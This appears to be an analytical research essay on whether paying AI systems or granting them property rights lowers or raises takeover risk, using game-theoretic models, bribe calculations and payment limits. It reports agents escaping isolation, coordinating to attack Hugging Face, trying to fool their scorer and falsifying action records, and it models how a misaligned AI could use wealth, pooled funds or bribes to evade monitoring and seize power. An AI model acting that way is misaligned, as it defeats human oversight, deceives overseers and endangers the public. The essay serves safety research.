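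Agents also use resources worth far more than any wage Thornley and MacAskill have in mind for a very risk-averse system. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a research project in which nine Claude agents used about $18,000 of computing, or about $2,000 each. At 10 cents a day, an agent would need nearly 55 years to earn that much.

The agents can't use these resources however they like. Mint reports that Anthropic has said publicly that an automated monitor checks all the agents' actions before they take effect. In August the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked somewhat over 20,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system looks at what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 a week reach a human.

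The low rate of blocking could mean that the agents rarely attempt anything suspicious or that the monitor often fails to recognise it, and we can't tell from the figures which is true. In either case, people read very little of what the agents do, and the volume is growing. Anthropic's engineers ship about eight times as much code as they used to, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*, and The Next Web reports that human review of the code has become the bottleneck.

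### An attack that cost the attackers nothing

The best evidence of what AI systems can do without money comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks. The company had meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents became able to run any program they liked on several of Hugging Face's servers.

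METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gives her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She found that the agents had formed large teams and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, whereas she had assumed that a few had broken out separately. Most of the attackers were seeking information about the automated scorer for their tests so that they could fool it. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied contained false records of an agent's actions.

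The agents owned nothing, and wages would probably have added little. At 10 cents a day, the 700 attackers would have earned $70 a day in total. They already had what they needed: computers to run on, a great deal of skill and a way to reach each other.

The agents also didn't need payment to cooperate. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, often under pressure from other agents. Several of those that volunteered ended their runs early. Cotra found that agents often wanted to help their peers even when it didn't help with their own task. Assadi's case for AI property rights relies on AI systems being bad at coordinating. These agents coordinated well for a few days, though they were all working on similar tests and had no property to dispute.

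Cotra thinks the incident was more than 50% of the way from the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover. This is her impression, and there is no agreed scale for measuring that distance. The agents were pursuing better scores, and controlling a few servers is very far from being able to defeat governments. But the incident shows that AI systems can use the access people give them to gain further, unauthorized access without buying anything.

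### What money offers that a job doesn't

An agent with $2,000 of its own could choose which project to spend it on, whereas an agent given $2,000 of computing for a research project is supposed to spend it on that project. Vetting would rule out some choices, but even a short list of permitted purchases would give the agent more freedom than most jobs do.

It would also have less to hide. If the purchasing system sends itself $200 with a false invoice, an auditor who finds the invoice has evidence of theft, but there is nothing wrong with the system spending the $10 it earns each month on processor time. The account can also disguise the $200, because one more payment may look normal if the system is allowed to receive and spend money. For a system with a lot of access, the account could therefore add more capability than the wages.

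Thornley and MacAskill answer that developers will probably shut down any system they see using its money suspiciously, and that a risk-averse system will be wary of this. They also propose having other AI systems monitor it. These measures should deter obvious preparations for a rebellion, but they are less effective against purchases that look harmless at the time, such as paying a freelancer for several months of honest work before asking for something else.

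A developer can also end its AI systems' access. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said it would restrict its agents' internet access and isolate them more strictly. A developer can do this to every agent it runs, or replace a model altogether, but it can't easily recover money that the model has already moved to a trust or a cryptocurrency wallet.

Finally, an AI system can give its money away. When a new model replaces an old one, the developer decides what the new one may do. But the old model could leave its savings to the new one, a person, or a system at another company. A transfer can therefore combine one holder's money with another's access.

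### What a job offers that money doesn't

The most important kind of access is access to the model weights. A rich outsider would have to steal the weights or bribe someone to get them. An agent that works on the developer's own systems may be much closer to having that access.

People also trust a system they have put to work. A company's computers will accept an instruction from an agent with the right credentials, but not from an outsider with a million dollars. The outsider could buy a small company and give itself credentials, but that takes months and leaves a record, and it couldn't do the same with a hospital network or an army at any price.

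AI agents working inside a developer also have access to confidential information. Anthropic said it redacted METR's assessment to remove confidential details that could help other developers move faster. Agents that lead a quarter of the company's research must handle some information of this kind every day. They may also learn how the monitoring works and what it tends to miss, which an outsider could hardly buy.

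Money can buy all of these things from a person or an AI system that already has them, but the seller may refuse, cheat or report the offer.

### Four systems with money

A research agent paid 10 cents a day inside a leading developer would earn $36.50 a year. It may use computing worth fifty times that on a single project, and it works close to the weights and the code. Thornley and MacAskill are clearly right about this agent, because its pay is too small to buy anything it lacks, even the help of a person to act for it. The account holding its pay could still matter if it could receive money from outside, because the agent might then put stolen money into it.

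The answer changes if the developer adds a large margin for error. At a thousand times the minimum, the agent would get $100 a day, or $36,500 a year. This is still small compared with its access, but it would pay for a part-time human helper, which the agent lacks in the invented table. The money's importance would then depend on whether the agent could spend it without anyone asking what the helper was for.

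A retired model with a large trust is in nearly the opposite position. Nobody is running it, so it has practically no chance of seizing power through access alone, and any chance it has comes from its holdings. If the trust held $1 billion and earned 4% a year, the interest would cover the rent on about 2,850 of the older chips around the clock, at $1.60 an hour each.

How dangerous this is depends mostly on the trustees. If they run the model for an hour each year to ask which charities it favours, it has little opportunity to plan anything. They control what information it gets about the past year, and they can refuse its requests. But if the trust document requires them to keep the model running and follow its instructions, the money restores the access the model lost when it was retired. The model would be out of date by then, but it could pay newer models to work for it.

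It might also try to bribe AI systems that still have jobs. Thornley and MacAskill consider whether outsiders could outbid a developer. In their example, a system with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) thinks there is a 51% chance that its developer will pay it $394, and at most a 50% chance that an outsider will honour an offer. The system will turn down the outsider even if the offer is the whole universe.

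This assumes that the system has to choose between the two. A system that did the outsider a secret favour might hope to keep its wages as well. The wages alone have an expected utility of about 0.5. With a large bribe on top, the system gets a utility of almost 1 if the outsider pays, and still has its wages to hope for if the outsider doesn't. Let d be the chance that the developer finds out, and suppose that the system would then lose both payments. It accepts the bribe if

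(1 − d) × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) > 0.5

which is true whenever d is less than a third. For a system with α = 0.01, $1,000 would be a large enough bribe, so on paper the trust could afford a million of them.

In practice, the trust couldn't make many offers before some system reported one. Thornley and MacAskill expect AI systems to suspect that any such offer is a test, which would raise d and make them think payment less likely. The developer doesn't have to outbid the trust if monitoring keeps the chance of discovery above a third.

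Someone who accepts a bribe can still stop cooperating later. In AD 193 the Praetorian Guard, the soldiers who protected the Roman emperor, murdered the emperor Pertinax and offered the throne to the highest bidder. Didius Julianus, a rich senator, won it by promising each man 25,000 sesterces. He had no army of his own, and when Septimius Severus marched on Rome with the legions of the Danube, the guards didn't fight for Julianus. He was dead about nine weeks after taking the throne. A retired model that had bought its way to power would be similarly vulnerable to anyone who commanded more loyal forces.

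Now suppose someone gives a wallet with $5,000 to a chatbot that answers questions about deliveries for an online shop. The chatbot can't use the internet or see its own weights, and it forgets each customer when the conversation ends. The money might multiply its chance of seizing power many times, as in the table, but the chance would still be well below one in ten thousand, and a human swindler with the same money and a laptop could do more.

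A much larger wallet would make an AI system more dangerous, mainly by letting it hire people. Truth Terminal is the closest real case, though its developer controlled the wallet. If the model had been able to spend its millions freely, it could have paid for staff and computers. It would then have resembled the retired model with a trust, but without trustees to refuse its requests.

The wallet could also matter because other instances may run on the same weights. A developer may use one model both to answer customers and to do its own research. If the instances share a goal and can reach each other, the chatbot's $5,000 is also available to the research agent. The whole set of instances then holds the money, with the access of the best-placed instance. In the invented table, this raises the capability the money adds from 0.0055 points to 2.2. The developer would therefore need to judge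 the wallet's safety by the access of the whole set, not by the chatbot's job alone.

The same problem arises on a larger scale if a billion AI instances pool their pay. One instance's wage does not measurably raise its chance of seizing power, but the combined $36.5 billion a year might raise the group's chance. Estimating the effect of each wage separately and adding up the results would miss this.

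Today's numbers are much lower. The 30,000 agents on Anthropic's platform would together earn $3,000 a day, or about $1.1 million a year, enough to pay several people or rent about 78 of the older chips. But giving each agent as much computing as the nine agents had for their project would cost $60 million.

Even with a billion instances, the access they have through their work would be worth far more than their wages, as long as that work is valuable. Their output would sell for about a thousand times their wages, so they could double their income by diverting 0.1% of it. Instances that could organise a common fund against their developers' wishes could probably also organise the misuse of their jobs. The agents that attacked Hugging Face organised such misuse without a common fund. Pooled money would then make an already dangerous group somewhat more dangerous, but stopping the payments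 would leave most of the danger in place.

The fund would matter much more if developers controlled the instances' work tightly and their money loosely. For example, all billion instances might do narrow jobs, such as captioning photographs, while other systems check everything they produce. No instance would have useful credentials or inside information, and combining their access wouldn't help much. But if their wages went into a fund they could spend as they liked, it would hold as much as Elon Musk paid for Twitter in under 15 months.

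## Whether payment can be limited without losing its purpose

Paying AI systems should make them less likely to attempt a takeover, but money they control could make an attempt more likely to succeed. Over any given period,

takeover risk = A × S

where A is the chance that a system makes an attempt and S is the chance that the attempt succeeds. Suppose that without payment A is 20% and S is 5%, for a risk of 1%. If payment halves A to 10% and raises S to 6%, the risk falls to 0.6%. (All the values of A and S in this section are illustrative.) Payment stops helping when S reaches 10%, because the risk is then 1% again.

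More generally, if payment multiplies A by m, it lowers the risk only while S stays below its old value divided by m.

| Payment cuts attempts by | S can rise from 5% to |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6% |
| 25% | 6.7% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 50% |

S rises because holdings add capability. If payment halves attempts, S can rise by up to five percentage points before the benefit is cancelled. The rise may be slow. If a system saved its pay, and its savings raised S by half a point every year, payment would reduce the yearly risk for ten years and increase it after that.

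The attempts that payment deters may also be the ones least likely to succeed. Suppose the 20% consists of a 10% chance of an attempt that would succeed 1% of the time and a 10% chance of one that would succeed 9% of the time. The system with a 1% chance of success is much easier to deter with payment. If payment deters only that system, attempts halve, but the risk falls only from 1% to 0.9%. Payment would then be harmful if the other system's holdings raised its chance of success from 9% to just over 10%.

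Failed attempts by AI systems can warn people. OpenAI restricted its agents' internet access after they attacked Hugging Face. A system that accepts payment and makes no attempt gives no such warning unless it is also paid to confess. Lukas Finnveden expects most of the benefit of deals with AI systems to come from such information, and would rather pay for it than for labour.

Nobody knows how much A would fall if AI systems were paid. Finnveden very roughly estimated that if a leading AI company promised 10% of its equity to AI systems, takeover risk would fall by about 0.14 percentage points. The figure is low partly because he thought it fairly unlikely that the systems would have hidden, misaligned preferences. He left out the downsides of keeping the promise, so the promise would increase the risk overall if giving AI systems the equity added more than 0.14 points.

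### Why a system might prefer trade to attack

Salib and Goldstein make the most developed argument that holdings would reduce the motive for a takeover, using a game to support AI property rights. In the game, people and a misaligned AI system can each attack or ignore the other. Attacking includes shutting the system down or retraining it when people do it, and means permanently stopping people from pursuing their goals when the system does it.

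| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI ignores | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Whatever people do, the system does better by attacking. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if they ignore it, and 1,000 instead of nothing if they attack. People are in the same position, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the system with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down.

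One remedy would be a right not to be deleted. People could still make the system work for them, but they would have to treat it somewhat better. In the model, the system then gets 1,500 for obeying and people get 3,500. Both prefer this to fighting, but the arrangement is fragile. If a successful one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give up more than 1,000 to keep the system obedient, leaving them with less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring it. The system would also expect people to take back such a large concession. A wage that people pay only to keep a system peaceful has the same weakness, since they gain by ending payment as soon as they feel safe.

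Trade is different because both sides profit from continuing it. In Salib and Goldstein's model, the two sides make small exchanges, such as processor time for a vaccine, and each side gains 3 from every exchange. Courts could enforce contracts of this size, as long as the AI system also had property rights. They couldn't enforce a promise never to attack, because after a successful attack there might be no court left. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained from a successful attack at the start.

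This calculation values future gains as highly as present ones. Salib and Goldstein write in a footnote that discounting would generally just mean more exchanges before cooperation is the better choice, but it can also mean that cooperation never is. With a discount rate of 10% a year, one exchange a day forever is worth about 11,500 today, which is better than attacking. One exchange a week is worth only about 1,640, and a system that expected people to stay peaceful would do better to attack them. The payoffs are schematic, as the article says, but the argument depends on trade being large compared with what a system could seize. A system that expects its developer to replace it next year has even less reason to wait.

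Trade must also stay worthwhile once AI systems are better than people at everything. Salib and Goldstein think it might, if the resource the systems are short of is one people don't need. A system short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers so it could use all its chips for thinking. But if it were short of energy, which people need to live, it might prefer to take theirs.

Even in the best version of the game, if each side expects the other to attack, both will. The article argues that granting rights early would help by showing AI systems that people intend to cooperate. It also cites evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. In one experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany were major trading partners in 1914 and still went to war.

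### What happens when the trading partner gets rich

Salib and Goldstein accept that a system with these rights could buy computing power, weapons or influence, but they argue that this matters less than it seems. Weak systems would remain controllable even with some money, and a system strong enough to beat humanity easily would be just as dangerous without rights. Rights would increase the danger only if a moderately powerful system used them to become that strong. In their model, such a system would attack if it had no rights, so at worst having them delays the conflict and makes it more destructive.

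This argument depends mostly on the claim that the system would attack anyway. Some systems might hold back because they expected to lose. Wealth could lead them to attack by improving their chances, which would raise both A and S. The article responds that a system needing only a little more money to become a threat was never weak, since it could persuade people to help it or copy itself across the internet. This resembles the argument that deployment access matters more than wages, and it has the same exception for a system that lacks only one thing and can get it with money.

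The article also gives an example of why a rich system might keep the peace. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side could then expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer a settlement that gave them more than that. But if the system's chance of winning rose to 90%, it could expect 72% from fighting and would prefer a settlement only if it got more than 72%.

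On these assumptions, limiting a system's wealth can make it more likely to attack. If people let a system own only 1% of everything, and it has an even chance of winning a war, it could expect forty times as much from war as from peace. The limit makes people safer if it also keeps the system weak, but if the system gets its power from its job, the limit mostly removes its reason to be satisfied with peace. This assumes the system is risk-neutral in resources. A very risk-averse one might be satisfied with far less than 1%.

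Salib and Goldstein would limit what AI systems do with their wealth more than how much they have. The law could forbid them to improve their own abilities without human oversight, or to invest in weapons or political influence. They might have to keep records of how they used computing power and give regulators copies of their weights. They would have no right to reproduce, since systems that could copy themselves freely might soon outnumber people, and no general right to privacy. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the system gain dangerous power, because many violations would do no immediate harm.

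Such penalties are possible only because the systems would own something. But a fine deters only a system that expects courts to still function after it carries out its plans. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest other ways to deter an attack. One is a shutdown mechanism that works only some of the time, which would make an attack less likely to succeed and less tempting to try. Another is a mechanism that would cripple the production of advanced chips if people were about to lose. This would hurt AI systems more than people, but setting it off by mistake would be dangerous.

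### Paying without handing over power

In *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, Tom Davidson requires that immediate compensation not pose risks. Finnveden applies the same condition to a much larger sum. He suggests that if a system gave convincing evidence of its own misalignment, a company could let it spend $1 billion however it chose, as long as the company made sure the spending didn't increase the risk of takeover. With a sum that large, safety depends heavily on how well the company can enforce the condition.

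Developers could limit payment in several ways. Each way suits some systems and leaves others with little reason to cooperate.

| Limit | Effect on S | Systems it could still satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Small sums | Tiny, unless many instances pool them | Very risk-averse ones |
| Vetted spending | Small if the vetting is good | Those with harmless wants |
| Payment after the danger has passed | None until then | Patient ones that trust the promise |
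| Compute in a secure environment | Small while the environment is secure | Those that want to think or go on running |
| Caps, taxes and expiry dates | Limits savings more than spending | Those that spend what they earn |
| Goods that give no power | Almost none | Those that want such goods |

Paying a single AI system small sums is safe, but the total across all systems also has to stay small. A developer that pays each instance 10 cents a day limits the group's financial power only if it also limits the number of instances or stops them from pooling their money.

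**Vetting** is easiest when a system wants something specific. A request for a tonne of paperclips needs little scrutiny, but a request for a scientific simulation needs much more, because the results might help the system design a weapon or a better model, and a misaligned system has good reason to describe its wants as harmless. Gifts to charity can also indirectly fund other things. If a system gives $1 million to a hospital, a human supporter who had planned to give the same amount could spend it on lobbying for AI systems instead.

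A vetter that works for the developer can also refuse any purchase it finds inconvenient, and a system that expects this will value the money less. An independent vetter with a published list of permitted purchases would be more credible. A system could use the list to plan ways around the limits, but it would also know what it could buy with the money.

**Deferred payment** gives a system nothing to use in a takeover until the payment is made, as long as the trustees stay honest. A patient system would value the deferred payment almost as much as an immediate one. But a system that discounts the future at 10% a year would value a dollar in twenty years at 15 cents today, and one that cares only about this week would value it at nothing. Someone also has to decide when the danger has passed, and the people who benefit from the delay shouldn't decide alone, because they could postpone payment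 forever.

Davidson would pay systems with long-term goals later and those with short-term goals immediately. One of his suggestions for the later payment is that a system that lowers the risk of catastrophe by x percentage points should get control of x% of the future's resources. He thinks people should prefer a guaranteed half of those resources to a 50% chance of having them all, though he doubts that people could credibly promise to give up that much.

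**Compute in a secure environment** could pay a system that wants to reflect on its values, work on mathematics or simply keep running. Davidson suggests an "easy retirement" in which a system that admits to being misaligned runs slowly on isolated machines. This wouldn't attract a system that wants something in the physical world, such as real paperclips. It also depends on the isolation working, and OpenAI thought it had isolated the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A retired system would have a long time to look for a way out. The developer could lower that risk by running the system more slowly, erasing its working notes or letting very little information leave the machines, but each of these would make retirement less valuable to the system.

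Caps and taxes are useful against slow accumulation, and they needn't make payment worthless. Salib and Goldstein note that foreign companies and immigrants who can't vote still have fairly secure property in most countries, because governments that taxed them too heavily would lose the benefits of trade. A tax on savings weakens a system's motive to cooperate less than a tax on wages does, because the system can still spend everything it earns.

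Money that loses value over time works like a tax on savings. In 1932, to encourage quick spending, the Austrian town of Wörgl paid workers in notes that lost 1% of their value each month unless the holder bought a stamp to renew them. If an AI system earned $10 a month in credits that lost 5% a month, its balance could never exceed $200, because at that point it would lose as much each month as it earned. But a billion instances each paid 10 cents a day in these credits could still build up a joint balance of about $61 billion. The method also fails if a system can turn its credits into something that lasts, such as gold or bitcoin, so it also requires vetting.

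Paying an AI system in goods that give it no power avoids many of these problems, if the system wants those goods. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research argued in 2026 that developers should satisfy unintended preferences that are easy to satisfy, as long as they haven't caught the system behaving dangerously. Refusing may needlessly turn a system that could have been cooperative into an opponent. For example, a system might want a high score in its records, which takes almost nothing to provide. Developers might also promise to preserve its weights or occasionally talk with it about a subject it likes.

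Even these goods can cause problems. If a system gets a high score however badly it works, the score can no longer train it to work well. A system that wants its score to stay high for ever may also want to control the data centre that stores it, which is much more dangerous. Physical goods can become money if other people want them. In prisoner-of-war camps during the Second World War, even prisoners who didn't smoke used cigarettes from the Red Cross as currency. A system could sell a warehouse full of paperclips, but it couldn't sell a number in its own records unless another system also valued that number.

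The limits work better together. A developer could pay small sums in credits that expire and buy only goods on an approved list, and set aside a larger reward for later. The system would then have very little to use against people, and the developer would still control nearly everything it had promised the system.

### Secure holdings and revocable ones

Matthew Barnett thinks this control defeats the purpose of paying. He asks us to imagine that aliens create a human in a laboratory and tell him that they may freeze him if he admits to goals they dislike, but will one day revive and pay him. He would have little reason to believe them, and he couldn't pursue his goals while frozen. Barnett concludes that payment needs legal rights behind it. Without them, an AI system can't be sure it will ever get to spend what it earns, so it may look for another way to get what it wants.

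Governments have had a similar problem with their creditors. In 1672 Charles II of England stopped repaying the London bankers who had lent him money, ruining several of them. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled the royal finances, and the government could borrow far more than before. Lenders trusted it more because the king had lost the power to break its promises by himself.

People would likewise lose some power over AI systems by making the systems' property secure. A holding that no developer, court or government could freeze would be the most credible kind of payment, but also the most likely to compound for decades and to stay with its owner even if people discovered that the owner was planning an attack. A compute budget that a developer can cancel at any time is safer for people but much less credible.

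Legal rights wouldn't remove the system's doubts either. Buck Shlegeris agrees with Barnett that payment would work better if courts enforced it, but he thinks this is a difference of degree. People often make deals with partners who might not pay, and a government could repeal AI property rights after granting them. Salib and Goldstein expect people to override the rights if AI systems do something frightening enough, and they offer this as a reason not to worry about granting rights too early. A system would presumably expect this too and trust the rights less.

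How confident a system must be of getting paid depends on what else it could do. If a very risk-averse (CARA) system with α = 0.01 gives a rebellion a 5% chance of success, it will accept about $6 when it thinks it has a 90% chance of being paid, and about $70 when it thinks the chance is only 10%. Weak systems could therefore accept deals that they think people will probably break, and people could keep the power to freeze the money. A system that gave itself an 80% chance of winning would need to think payment more than 80% likely. Revocable payment therefore works best for the systems least able to take over, and systems that would be satisfied only with secure property may be too dangerous to be given it.

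People can earn AI systems' trust without giving up control by keeping their promises while the sums are small. The $4,000 that Greenblatt and Fish donated for Claude 3 Opus is a modest start. Davidson suggests that paying systems promptly when they admit to being misaligned would make promises of later payment more believable. He would also look for past systems that had cooperated and pay them as soon as this was cheap. When a system spends a payment at once, the payment adds to the record of kept promises but not to the system's savings.

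A record of small payments is limited evidence that a company would make a large one. A company that has paid 10 cents a day for three years hasn't shown that it would hand over $1 billion, because it had almost nothing to gain by breaking the smaller promise. The AI system also has to believe the record, and its developer controls much of what it sees. Independent trustees could help by publishing their accounts. Developers could also help by treating many earlier systems honestly, because that history would be harder to fake than one set of documents.

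Developers could also remove their own financial incentive to cancel a payment. Trustees could hold the money and freeze it only if an outside panel finds evidence of a planned attack. If the panel upholds the freeze, the money would go to a charity that neither the developer nor the trustees control. A developer that could otherwise save $1 billion by making a false accusation would then gain nothing from it. The AI system would still risk a mistaken decision, but it would no longer depend on the developer's goodwill. People could still stop the money from funding a takeover, which is the power they most need to keep.

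An arrangement like this gives a system less than ownership does, and Barnett might reasonably object that the system itself could still be shut down. Shlegeris thinks a misaligned system that made a deal should keep its freedom, as long as it doesn't use that freedom to break laws or seize power through deception. He compares the ideal arrangement to employment, where a company pays its staff and also takes precautions against theft. The comparison works less well for a system that its employer can retrain to stop complaining. A promise not to retrain a system that reveals unwelcome goals may therefore be worth more to the system than extra money. But a developer that kept this promise would have to live with a misaligned system or keep it somewhere safe.

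### Systems that no limit would satisfy

A risk-neutral system judges its options by the share of all future resources it expects to get. In Finnveden's example, people offer such a system half of those resources. There might be a 50% chance that they would really pay, and the system halves its estimate again because it can't fully trust the evidence. The offer is then worth 12.5% of all future resources, and the system will reject it if it thinks a takeover has a better than 12.5% chance of success. If people did keep the promise, they would have given up half of all future resources to prevent a fairly unlikely takeover.

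A weak risk-neutral system would accept less. If it thought it had a 0.1% chance of taking over and a 50% chance of being paid, it would want at least 0.2% of everything. That share might be affordable as a promise about the distant future. Paid today, 0.2% of the world's personal wealth alone would be about $1.1 trillion, which no developer could hand over without breaking Davidson's rule. Small sums, expiring credits and easy retirement would be worth practically nothing to this system, so only the deferred promise could influence it, and only if the system believed it.

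Davidson considers an AI system that cannot take over by itself but could help a later, stronger one in return for a promised reward. People would have to make a better offer, and the two sides might keep outbidding each other. He thinks people would have an advantage with systems of roughly human ability, which can see what people have promised but know almost nothing about the AI that might eventually win. Finnveden is also more hopeful when systems have different goals and coordinate badly, because each would expect to get little from a takeover led by another.

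Some systems might want things that people should never provide, such as control over people or the power to make them suffer. A system might also object on principle to human control and regard any wage as a bribe. Developers have to rely on security and monitoring for systems like these, and for any system that is nearly certain it could take power. Payment might still help by persuading other systems to report them.

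Thornley and MacAskill would make such cases rarer by training AI systems to be risk-averse before paying them. One objection is that payment is insurance against a failure of training, and this plan relies on training to make the insurance affordable. Developers who can give a system a precise attitude to risk might also be able to give it the right goals, which would make payment unnecessary. If training fails to give it the right goals, it may also fail to give it the right attitude to risk.

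Risk aversion may be easier to teach than human values, because a developer can calculate exactly which of two gambles a CARA agent should choose, while nobody can write down human values that exactly. However, a capable system that wanted to take over could work out the right answers and give them without being risk-averse. The worst failures would then tend to occur together, because the systems that had hidden their goals would also be the ones that had faked their caution.

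How often risk aversion and willingness to accept small wages occur in the same system greatly affects what payment can achieve. Suppose again that unpaid systems would attempt a takeover 20% of the time and succeed in 5% of attempts. If nine out of ten of the systems that would have tried are truly risk-averse and accept small wages, attempts fall to 2%, and payment helps unless it raises the chance of success to 50% or more. If only three out of ten are, attempts fall to 14%, and payment does harm if it raises the chance of success above about 7%.
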